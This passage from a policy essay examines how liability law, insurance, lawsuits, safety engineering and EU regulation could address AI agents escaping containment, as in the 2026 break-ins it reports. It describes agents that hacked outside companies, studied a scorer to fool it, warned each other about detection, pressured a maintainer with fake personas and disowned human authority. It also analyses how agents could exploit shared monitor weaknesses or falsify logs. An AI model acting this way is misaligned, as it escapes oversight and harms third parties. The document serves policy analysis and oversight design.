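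Negligence is the most widely available claim because it requires no sale. The company must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a legally recognised injury, as a former Federal Trade Commission official explained at a congressional panel that Keith (2026) covers in *Panel*. The duty is easy to show because everybody owes it to anyone they foreseeably put at risk, according to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. Two years before the break-ins of 2026, they gave the example of researchers who ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought that existing law could make the developer pay for failing to contain the worm carefully.

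An AI developer could not defend itself by showing that its rivals were equally careless. In 1932, an American court found a tugboat negligently equipped because it had no working radio receiver, although few tugs carried one. A radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) infers from such cases that voluntary safety standards for AI may already have some legal force, since courts can use them to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

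But courts usually consider care only narrowly. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares this to a road accident. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the driver needed such a large car or should have made the trip. Similarly, a court would ask whether the developer had isolated its test machines properly, but probably not whether it should have trained the agent at all. If the developer took every standard precaution and the agent got out anyway, the freight company would probably lose its case.

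The company must also show that the harm was foreseeable. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the newspaper that this could be difficult when a model does something harmful for the first time. It should be much easier once something similar has happened. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, no developer can plausibly claim that it never imagined an agent breaking out of a hacking test.

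Huang also mentioned laws against unauthorised entry, but these don't fit an escaped agent well. Common Dreams explains that the main federal hacking statute punishes people who gain access intentionally or knowingly, and also allows victims to sue. OpenAI's staff did not know their agents were in Hugging Face's servers. Some criminal statutes require only recklessness, but where prosecutors have to prove intent, Calo sees "the possibility of victims without perpetrators".

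**Defective design.** Suppose the developer had sold the agent to a customs broker, and the agent deleted the freight company's records while doing the broker's paperwork. The freight company can sue the developer under product liability law even though it didn't buy the agent. American courts began to drop the requirement of a contract in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), and Sharkey points out that even a pedestrian could then sue a carmaker. The freight company must first persuade the court that the agent is a product. van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that courts usually refused to treat software as a product if it was not part of a physical object.

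Most courts then apply some form of risk-utility test, in which the jury weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits. The freight company might argue that the agent should have asked permission before deleting anything outside the broker's own network. If these requests would cost the agent's users a total of $20 million a year in lost time but prevent $50 million a year in damage, the existing design is hard to defend. Some courts require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, such as one that asks permission, that keeps most of the benefits and removes much of the risk.

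That demand is hardest to meet where developers understand their systems least. If nobody knows how to stop an agent from occasionally deleting other people's files, the plaintiff has no better design to point to. A court applying a looser test could still find that the agent does more harm than good, but it would then be deciding whether the developer should sell agents at all. An older test is whether a product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, but it gives little guidance here because developers themselves warn the public that their agents may misbehave.

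Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* proposes treating break-ins by AI agents as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, so that even a careful developer would have to pay for the harm. It lists the six factors that courts consider: how likely the activity is to cause harm, how serious that harm would be, whether care can eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and how valuable it is to the community.

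Hacking tests on frontier models are uncommon, and the harm could be serious. But known break-ins are rare compared with the number of test runs, and the tests are valuable because they reveal what a model can do. Location matters little for software that can reach any computer on the internet. The hardest factor to assess is whether care can eliminate the risk. Huang says that containment is an engineering problem. If he is right, the freight company should sue for negligence because the developer failed to solve it. If careful developers cannot reliably contain their agents, the case for strict liability is much stronger. The company has an argument either way, but it may not know which one to make until it sees the developer's records.

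Mondaq's article treats the UK AI Security Institute's tests as a clearer case for strict liability. Across 122 sessions, the institute found 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs. In the most serious one, an agent invented online personas to pressure a software project's maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, so the danger came from the activity itself, not from poor containment. But the tester was a public body, and Weil thinks officials respond more to political pressure than to the threat of damages.

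Courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they generally do not apply the rule to a dangerous object after its maker has sold it. The rule therefore suits tests and internal use better than released models. Supporters want legislators to settle the matter. Danielle Citron, in *Responsabilidad objetiva para los ejecutivos del sector de la IA*, wants strict liability for the leading developers, which she thinks might make them slow down until they could work safely. Twenty years earlier, she proposed the same rule for databases of sensitive personal information, but American legislators and courts did not adopt it.

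### A trillion-dollar firm and a $20 trillion risk

All these doctrines assume that the developer can pay. If a developer worth $1 trillion runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $20 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $20 trillion ÷ 1,000, or $20 billion. But a court cannot collect more than the developer has, so the developer's expected payment is at most $1 trillion ÷ 1,000, or $1 billion. In general, if *p* is the probability of an accident, *H* the harm and *W* the firm's worth, the expected harm is *pH*, but the firm's expected payment is at most *p* times the smaller of *H* and *W*.

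| Harm if the accident happens | Expected harm | Most the firm can expect to pay |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $5 trillion | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| $20 trillion | $20 billion | $1 billion |

A better containment system that cost $2 billion and halved the risk of the $20 trillion harm would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, so the developer ought to buy it. But a firm that cared only about money would not buy it, because it would save the firm only $500 million in expected damages. Strict liability does not help, because the firm's assets limit what it pays under any liability rule.

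The threat of lawsuits can work as intended for harm of up to $1 trillion. By comparison, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, one of the most expensive industrial accidents in history, cost BP about $65 billion, and the company survived. So Huang's position is reasonable for most of the accidents that AI agents are likely to cause soon. It is weakest for the catastrophes that worry supporters of the loss-of-control framing, and for small developers. A start-up worth $10 billion that ran the same risk could expect to pay at most $10 million.

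Even the $1 billion is too high an estimate. A developer's market value depends on its future profits, and it would collapse after a catastrophe, leaving much less for the victims. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit damages because they find enormous liability unfair, and that a victim may never discover that AI was involved. Many claims also settle for less. Citron estimates that Meta could have faced about $50 billion in penalties over its harm to children if every state had taken it to court as successfully as New Mexico did. More than 40 states instead settled for about $17 billion, and Meta will pay the full sum only if its rivals change their platforms too.

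If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit, and no award of damages could repair the harm, however rich the developer was.

The calculation leaves out some reasons to be careful. Managers do not want to die in a catastrophe or go to prison for causing one, and a prison sentence does not depend on the company's assets. But prosecutors who have to prove intent or recklessness will struggle to convict managers who sincerely believed their system was safe.

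### Charging for near misses

To get round the limit on what a firm can pay, Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe when an AI system does a small amount of harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused one. The developer would then pay for the danger while it still had money and the courts were still open.

In Weil's example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate those people. But neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to deceive anyone, and a more capable system with the same tendency might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Weil would make whoever was responsible pay for running that larger risk.

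The size of the award depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. In the example above, ordinary damages leave $19 trillion of the possible harm uncovered. If there are *k* near misses, punitive damages for each must be (*H* − *W*) ÷ *k* to cover the rest. With 1,000 near misses, that is $19 billion each, which a trillion-dollar firm can pay. With 20, it is $950 billion, which would take nearly everything the firm had and leave it with little to lose the next time. With ten, it is $1.9 trillion, more than the firm is worth.

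Weil acknowledges this limit and would consider making developers obtain approval in advance, as drug companies do, if warning shots turn out to be rare. Warning shots might well be rare for the agents that Cohen and colleagues describe, which behave well until they can succeed. Punitive damages would work best for reckless agents like those of 2026, whose faults showed early.

Courts would also have to estimate *k* and the size of the catastrophe, and nobody knows how to do either. The evidence about loss of control is too weak to show whether the Hugging Face incident was one of ten such warnings or one of a million. Weil wants safety researchers to develop methods for making these estimates. Until they do, two juries could reach figures thousands of times apart for the same break-in.

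The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be lawful. If the freight company's loss was $5 million, that suggests a maximum of less than $50 million, not $19 billion. In Weil's favor, the Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million on actual damages of $19,000 in 1993, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But that scheme threatened the plaintiff, whereas Weil wants to charge developers for a danger to the whole world. In 2007, the Court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case.

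A developer that expected to pay billions for a near miss would also have a strong reason to hide it. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not notice until Anthropic told them. Punitive damages on this scale would therefore need some regulation alongside them, including a duty to report incidents and penalties for concealing them.

Another common objection is that heavy liability would stifle innovation. Weil replies that it should slow a developer only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is when society should want the developer to slow down. This is a good answer as long as courts can get the figures roughly right rather than guessing.

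### When insurers can act as regulators

A government could also require developers to buy insurance. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the developer's laboratory, charge more for dangerous practices and refuse to cover the worst ones. But insurance creates moral hazard, because a firm that has passed its losses on to an insurer has less reason to avoid them.

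*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines which effect is likely to be stronger. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. They have also underpriced risks to win customers, and encouraged policyholders to meet requirements superficially or hide information. Trout concludes that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the firm's customers. Manufacturers already have a reason to avoid injuring their customers, because other buyers would go elsewhere. The freight company was never a customer, so it cannot put that pressure on the firm.

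Trout thinks frontier developers have other reasons to take too little care. They are racing for market share, they bear the whole cost of safety research that also benefits their rivals, and their founders tend to be overconfident. Insurers will not correct this by default, partly because ordinary policies exclude catastrophic risks. Trout therefore recommends a narrow legal mandate that would encourage a single specialised insurer, preferably one the developers own jointly, to cover a few major developers for catastrophes only. A developer could not meet the mandate through its own insurance subsidiary, because it would still bear the risk. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in the answer, though a mandate for one specialised insurer would not obviously favour every such company.

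If the start-up worth $10 billion had to buy $100 billion of insurance, far more money would be at stake in its decisions, and the insurer would want to know what the start-up was doing with its agents. The trillion-dollar developer can already pay the first $100 billion itself, so the main benefit of insurance would be an outside inspector who did not share the founders' optimism. No insurer could pay $20 trillion, so the largest risks would remain uncovered.

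Nuclear power is the usual model, and Keith reports that the congressional panel discussed it. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must have insurance, and the law limits their liability for an accident. Victims can expect to receive compensation quickly, but Kierans and colleagues note that the cap does not limit the harm itself. Weil rejects a cap for AI because he thinks the main purpose of liability is to make developers careful. In the nuclear industry, regulators enforce care by licensing and inspecting the plants. Capping liability for AI without similar oversight would widen the gap in the worked example.

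### What legislatures have changed

Recent laws make it easier to sue over AI but don't address the largest harms. California's AB 316 rules out the defence that a system acted autonomously, which answers the complaint that talk of rogue agents lets companies escape responsibility. But a developer can still deny that it caused the harm, or argue that the victim was partly to blame. The second argument could work in hacking cases, since some of Anthropic's agents got in through weak passwords. If the freight company had protected its records with an obvious password, a Californian court might reduce its damages.

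The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product, a question that American courts have left open. It gave member states until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely.

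The directive would not help the freight company, and Hugging Face could not have used it either, because only natural persons can claim under it and it does not cover data that people use for professional purposes. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in claims outside product law, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues record. Businesses in Europe still depend mainly on national negligence law.

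### Suing to stop development

American states have gone further in court than in their statutes. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 for deceptive practices, negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*. These claims mostly concern a product and how OpenAI sells it. In September, Uthmeier asked the court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing any new model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. The motion calls ChatGPT an "unacceptably risky product", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), but the requested order would apply during development, long before OpenAI had a product to sell.

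Eight more states sued separately on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that OpenAI misled people, especially children and their parents, about the safety of a chatbot that reinforces delusions and has helped users to harm themselves or others. They also want the courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that Arkansas asked for a halt to the testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards. The Kansas complaint describes agents that hacked other companies and wrote themselves instructions in which they declared that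 they no longer answered to "corporations or governments", according to an extract in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*.

According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that it had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving them. It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. That second point is fair, because an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Google, whose models have also broken into other organisations' systems.

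Unlike damages, an injunction can stop an activity before anyone gets hurt, so its effect does not depend on how much the developer can pay. But a judge who granted the Florida motion would have to decide who counts as an independent third party, what safeguards are sufficient and when OpenAI had complied. A licensing agency normally does this work, with specialist staff and published rules. And no one can currently test a model to verify that its developer has kept a promise to ensure alignment with human values.

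The attorneys general tend to describe unreleased models in terms used for products. In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model responsible. OpenAI had not released it, and that difference could decide a case under product liability law.

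### A product bill with a control test

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a bill for state legislatures to adopt. It would treat every frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. Like AB 316, it rules out the defence that the model acted autonomously. It would also make developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable for harm they helped cause, and cancel contracts in which a customer agrees to bear the developer's liability under the Act.

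So far this is purely the product-safety framing, but the bill also addresses loss of human control. It defines a frontier model partly by the death, injury or disruption that the model could cause if it operated "without meaningful human control". When a court decides whether a model is defective, it must consider whether the model gave people a "genuine capacity" to "understand, direct, and countermand its operations" and so prevent the harm. A model could therefore be defective because nobody could stop it in time.

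The details resemble the definition of loss of control that includes a time limit. The court would ask whether operators could intervene "in time relative to the speed and reversibility of model action", had enough information to notice the danger, and had real authority to override the system. An off switch that people could not use under realistic conditions would not be a sufficient defense for the developer. The required controls vary with the model's autonomy, from human approval of each action to limits that the developer builds in and monitors.

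If the agent in the freight company example deleted the records in four seconds and the broker's staff could review its actions only the next morning, their control mechanism could not have prevented the harm. Under the bill, that would count against the developer. The company would still need to prove a defect under the state's existing doctrines, but its argument would be much clearer than if it had to find a better design. The bill would also help the company with evidence, because developers would have to keep safety records for six years after releasing or deploying a model, and a court could assume that any missing records would have hurt the developer's case.

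Several other factors concern how a developer builds and runs its models, including how well it protects the weights from theft and whether it has tested its controls outside the laboratory. The bill therefore combines the two framings, taking its safety standard largely from the fear of losing control and its means of enforcement from product liability. A court could punish a developer for poor control, but only after someone had been harmed and sued.

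A different objection applies to the section of the bill that treats a model's harmful outputs as products, whether or not anybody foresaw them. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* warns that broad liability for what chatbots tell people would make developers withhold useful information. It cites a 1991 case in which two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court would not treat the book's contents as a defective product, because it feared the effect on writers and publishers. The objection has some force against lawsuits over bad advice, though a federal trial court declined in 2025 to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. It has much less force when an agent deletes a database, because that act hardly expresses an idea.

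It is unclear whether the bill would cover a model that was never released. It applies whenever a resident of the state suffers harm, and its definition of a deployer includes a company that uses a model only for its own purposes. But it keeps the state's existing product liability doctrines, which normally require that someone has sold or distributed the product, and it does not expressly remove that requirement. OpenAI could therefore argue that the bill does not cover its research model. If the argument succeeded, Hugging Face would have to rely on a negligence claim, which the bill still allows.

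The bill does not require insurance or provide for punitive damages. Under its control test, a court might find the trillion-dollar developer responsible for a $20 trillion catastrophe, but the developer could still expect to pay no more than $1 billion for running the risk.

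## The case for treating AI as an ordinary technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case that AI needs no exceptional rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They argue that people can keep control of AI, as they have of other tools, without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. Calling AI normal does not imply that its effects will be small, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

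### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. But they think people would lose control only if capable systems also acquired power, meaning the ability to change the world. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that enough capability brings power, so they concentrate on giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI systems from acquiring that much power.

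One reason for their optimism is that new technologies spread slowly. Electric power did little for productivity until factory owners redesigned their buildings around it, nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it partly relied on doctors having spotted the sepsis first.

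Organisations tend to give a system more authority only after it has proved reliable with less. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it steals them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the owner to shut it down and redesign it long before anyone lets it make important decisions.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues against requiring a person to approve every action an AI system takes. That person would soon approve everything without looking, or the company would lose business to a rival that skipped the step. The paper favors methods that engineers already use elsewhere. Monitoring software can call in a person only when something looks wrong. Circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, halt operations when a measurement passes a set limit. Under the principle of least privilege, each program can access only what its task requires.

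Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. Astronomers once gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. Unlike observing an asteroid, however, studying capable agents can itself add to the risk, because developers learn about them largely by building and running them.

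They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm wherever it comes from. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but a good email filter helps in either case. They oppose "nonproliferation", such as licences to build powerful models or bans on open weights. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, and that if everyone depended on a few models, one flaw could expose everyone.

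The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) develops this argument. The paper argues that restrictions can provide a delay of a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. It admits that governments have neglected resilience, which is harder than restricting a few companies because it takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies.

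### The predictions after 2026

The economic predictions held up well in the first year. By May 2026, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Narayanan and Kapoor take these findings from the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but not about safety. National averages could still hide losses among particular groups of workers.

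The causes of the 2026 break-ins also fit their account. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames faulty test environments that cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented. Hugging Face's response supports their warning about restrictions. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the company needed a capable model to analyse the attack but could not use the leading American ones, because the US government had made their developers limit the models' cybersecurity abilities. It used a Chinese model instead.

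Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a Cornell student's experiment that spread to about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The worm did a lot of damage but also prompted government and industry to prepare for deliberate attacks. This is how resilience is supposed to work, provided people can still clean up after the accident.

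Other predictions look weaker. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) summarised their thesis as "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." But OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during tests, and some had already misbehaved in training. The thesis could still hold if a test counts as deployment, but then slow adoption would no longer offer much protection, because a developer can start hundreds of agents without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt anything. In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI; the same is true of an agent that breaks into a network by itself.

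The story of the thieving robot was also too optimistic about its owner, because OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after finding agents abusing internal software. The agents also took access to Hugging Face themselves, rather than being granted it after a long period of good behaviour.

The original essay also predicted that agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were both ineffective and dangerous, since they failed to improve their scores but still got into 41 of the company's servers.

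Narayanan and Kapoor have qualified their position. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves recursively. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) offered a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They maintain that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but write that controlling agents is not a solved problem. This is consistent with their earlier description of deception as an engineering problem, since engineering problems can be unsolved. It leaves regulators to decide what developers may do until the control problem is solved.

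The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will eventually be better than people at everything they can do. That may be true of the debate about jobs, but the debate about control is over whether people can keep capable systems from gaining power. The agents of 2026 gained some power without being better than people at everything.

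Narayanan and Kapoor's test for extraordinary intervention allows more regulation than their general tone suggests. Under it, a measure is more extraordinary if it responds to anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, if it burdens people who are not directly responsible, and if it bypasses normal lawmaking. A statute requiring developers to isolate their hacking tests would respond to harm that developers' own tests have already caused, and a legislature could pass it in the usual way. Their objections apply much more strongly to a ban on open-weight models, which would burden everyone who uses them to stop a few criminals.

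### Blaming the machine

Some critics object to the language of rogue or escaping AI because it blames a machine for what a company did. The law professor Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, argues that OpenAI's first announcement also advertised its models, by describing them as so capable that they had hacked a real company by accident. She objects that the company described its own failure with awe, and that people who warn about powerful AI then repeated the sales pitch. She does not think OpenAI staged the incident.

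Klonick thinks this leads to the wrong laws, because legislators who believe the machine was too powerful will demand a kill switch. In her view, the actual problem was that a company turned off its safeguards, set up its containment badly and had no outside oversight. Bad rules, such as those behind cookie notices, are also hard to replace. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, similarly argues that people decided to switch off the safeguards and that the models were following a prompt that asked for complex attacks.

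These critics are right about who is responsible, but Klonick goes too far when she writes that the models got out because "someone left the door open". She wrote this in July, a month before OpenAI published its technical report. The agents had found previously unknown flaws in the software around them, even after OpenAI made repairs. The prompt had not told them to attack Hugging Face. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that they apparently chose that target themselves. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had reduced the safeguards and that the agents' actions were misaligned with their tasks.

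Regulators need to know what AI agents did in order to specify adequate containment, and describing their actions doesn't excuse the company. A zoo in Omaha, Nebraska, faced a similar problem in 1968, when an orangutan called Fu Manchu kept getting out of his enclosure. The head keeper was ready to fire whoever was leaving the door unlocked, until the staff found that Fu Manchu was opening it with a piece of wire he hid in his mouth. The zoo was responsible for him throughout, but firing a keeper would not have stopped the escapes.

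"Loss of control" is less open to this objection than "escape" because it describes something that happens to the people in charge. Losing control of a car does not usually excuse the driver. California's AB 316 already bars developers from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

Klonick rejects the story of a machine too powerful to contain, but she still wants rules on how developers run their systems. Her proposals include mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment, and security standards for internal tests. She notes that most existing and proposed AI rules do not apply to internal deployment.

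### Harms that are already here

Another objection is that fear of a future catastrophe distracts governments from harm that AI does now. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list discrimination, inequality, mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations and the decline of the free press. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these harms matter far more than catastrophic ones, because they come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends, which can happen even when the system is perfectly controlled.

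Some present harms are less political. The Indian Express' *AI's real danger is not the future* describes a conservation project in Bengaluru that used a coding agent, Claude Code, to clear out temporary files. A misplaced quotation mark made the command delete the project's records. The agent took four minutes to notice, and when it tried to stop the deletion, its safety system blocked the attempt twice. The project lost about 15% of its records, including photographs of temples and old inscriptions.

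Whether one concern displaces the other depends on how legislators and campaigners spend their time. There is at least one clear example of a trade, since Leicht would accept some scams and job losses to save political capital for rules on frontier development. People who suffer those harms could reasonably object. But the eight states that sued OpenAI in October campaigned on both harm to children and the danger of self-improving models, and probably got more attention for both. The break-ins of 2026 were present harms too, and Hugging Face had to pay for the repairs.

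A legislature can also pass laws on both loss of control and product safety. A review on Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against current harms such as deepfakes. Incident reports would help investigators whether an agent had deleted photographs or hacked a company. Conflict is harder to avoid when a measure against one danger worsens another. Narayanan and Kapoor think promoting open models would spread power more widely, but concede that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They doubt policymakers can find a useful compromise on this.

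### Accidents as failures of control

Safety engineers may find the contrast between safety and control strange. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long argued that accidents happen when the people and devices responsible for a system fail to keep it within safe limits. Her theory is called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes).

A simple example is a worker filling a tank from a pipe. The worker is the controller, and the tank is the controlled process. Opening or closing the valve is a control action, and the gauge reading is feedback. The worker's process model is a belief about how full the tank is and how fast the water is rising. If the gauge sticks, the belief is wrong and the tank overflows. The tank can also overflow with every part working, and engineers who look only for broken parts would miss the cause. For example, two workers might share the job and each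 expect the other to close the valve.

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is the method for finding such problems in advance. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They draw the control loops, ask how each control action could be unsafe, and work out what might cause that. As Barrett and colleagues explain, a control action can be unsafe in four ways, and incidents described above include an example of each:

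- **The controller does not act when it should.** On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop.
- **The controller acts when it should not.** In Bengaluru, the safety system blocked the agent's attempts to stop deleting files.
- **The controller acts at the wrong time.** OpenAI stopped its hacking tests on 20 July, a week after the agents had broken into Hugging Face.
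- **The action lasts for the wrong length of time.** OpenAI's pause in early July ended too soon, and agents reached the internet again the day after tests resumed.

Barrett and colleagues applied the method in 2025 to a basic loop in which people control a system that contains AI. They produced a table of ways control could fail and tried it on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. Many failures come from a mistaken process model. People may believe a system has the goal they intended when it has learned a different one, or they may underestimate what it can do. Other failures come from the controllers' incentives. A company may see that it should switch a system off but depend on it too much to do so, or it may relax its precautions after a year in which it avoided problems only by luck.

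*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) looked more closely at the organisation, using public documents to model a typical frontier developer whose staff use a coding agent, then applying STPA and two related methods. The documents did not name anyone responsible for four important tasks: maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting a model. They named someone who could expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it.

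The researchers also found that people might give a correct order to stop an agent too late. Monitoring could lag behind the agent by 30 minutes, and reviewers might approve its code before the monitoring results arrived. Safeguards could weaken without anyone making an obvious mistake. Over several months, staff might grant exceptions to the access rules and delete alarms that had never caught anything, while the same number of reviewers checked more and more code. Installing a better model could immediately make the monitoring out of date.

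Testing the model alone would not reveal any of these gaps, because they concern the people and procedures around it. But the evidence comes from documents rather than from observing developers at work, so a developer may have appointed someone to pause its models without saying so. The researchers also used language models to suggest some of the failure scenarios, and did not confirm that any of the scenarios occur in practice.

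Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI capabilities have advanced faster than the ability to detect loss of control. In Leveson's terms, developers have strengthened their control actions by locking down test environments, but their feedback is still poor.

The objection is largely correct, because losing control of an AI agent is the kind of accident that safety engineers already study. But they study such accidents by examining the organisation that operates the system, often before any customer is involved. Their approach therefore supports rules on how developers build and run AI, which is what advocates of the loss-of-control framing want.

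### When the process models its controller

Unlike a tank, an AI agent can predict what its overseers will check and choose its actions accordingly. Barrett and colleagues include this possibility in their table. If an agent conceals its goals, its overseers have a faulty process model, and if it falsifies a log, they have faulty feedback. The method can therefore describe deception. Engineers have also long applied STPA to organisations, where people can anticipate their supervisors' checks and sometimes lie.

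It is harder to know how much protection the resulting safeguards give. Suppose each of two monitors misses 1% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one dangerous action in 10,000. But an agent that knows the weaknesses of both monitors can look for an action that both are almost certain to miss. If it finds one, a third monitor with the same weakness would not help.

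OpenAI's agents did a crude version of this when they attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the automated scorer, though they were wrong about how the scorer worked. According to The Indian Express, some agents also gave up their own runs to tell the others how they had been detected. The outside investigators found that agents rarely tried to deceive people, so the incident is evidence that agents will study an automated controller, but not that they routinely plot against human ones.

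FRAM, one of the related methods in the 2026 study, analyses how ordinary variations in people's work can combine into an accident. It assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, and the researchers acknowledge that this assumption fails if an agent adapts strategically to avoid monitoring. STPA does not need the assumption, but its users would have to treat the agent as an opponent. For example, they might measure network traffic with equipment that the agent cannot reach, instead of relying on logs that it can edit.

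Barrett and colleagues did not analyse groups of cooperating agents or self-improving systems, and they leave open whether the method works for AI far more capable than people. They suggest that even if no effective control structure is possible for such an AI, trying to model one could show designers that they should not build the system. Safety engineers would then agree with Cohen and colleagues, who want to forbid agents that nobody can safely test.

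## How European law joins the two framings

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, began as product-safety law. During negotiations, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, and the accompanying code of practice includes loss of control among the risks for developers to assess. The Act therefore contains both framings, but most of its duties still depend on someone putting a product on the market.

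### A product with a purpose

Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, trace the core of the Act to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general scheme for goods such as toys and lifts. The framework follows the steps usual in established industries: essential requirements, technical standards, an assessment before sale and supervision afterwards. The Act adds risk tiers based on what an AI system is for.

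The AI Act bans some uses of AI and leaves most others largely to self-regulation. Between these is a list of high-risk uses, which includes ranking job applicants. A company that sells software for this must manage the risks, check its training data, keep records and make sure that a person can oversee the system. Two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to turn these requirements into technical standards. The company then carries out a conformity assessment itself, though some other products need an outside body for this, and attaches the CE mark. It can then sell the software in all 27 member states, where national market surveillance authorities can investigate the software and order its withdrawal.

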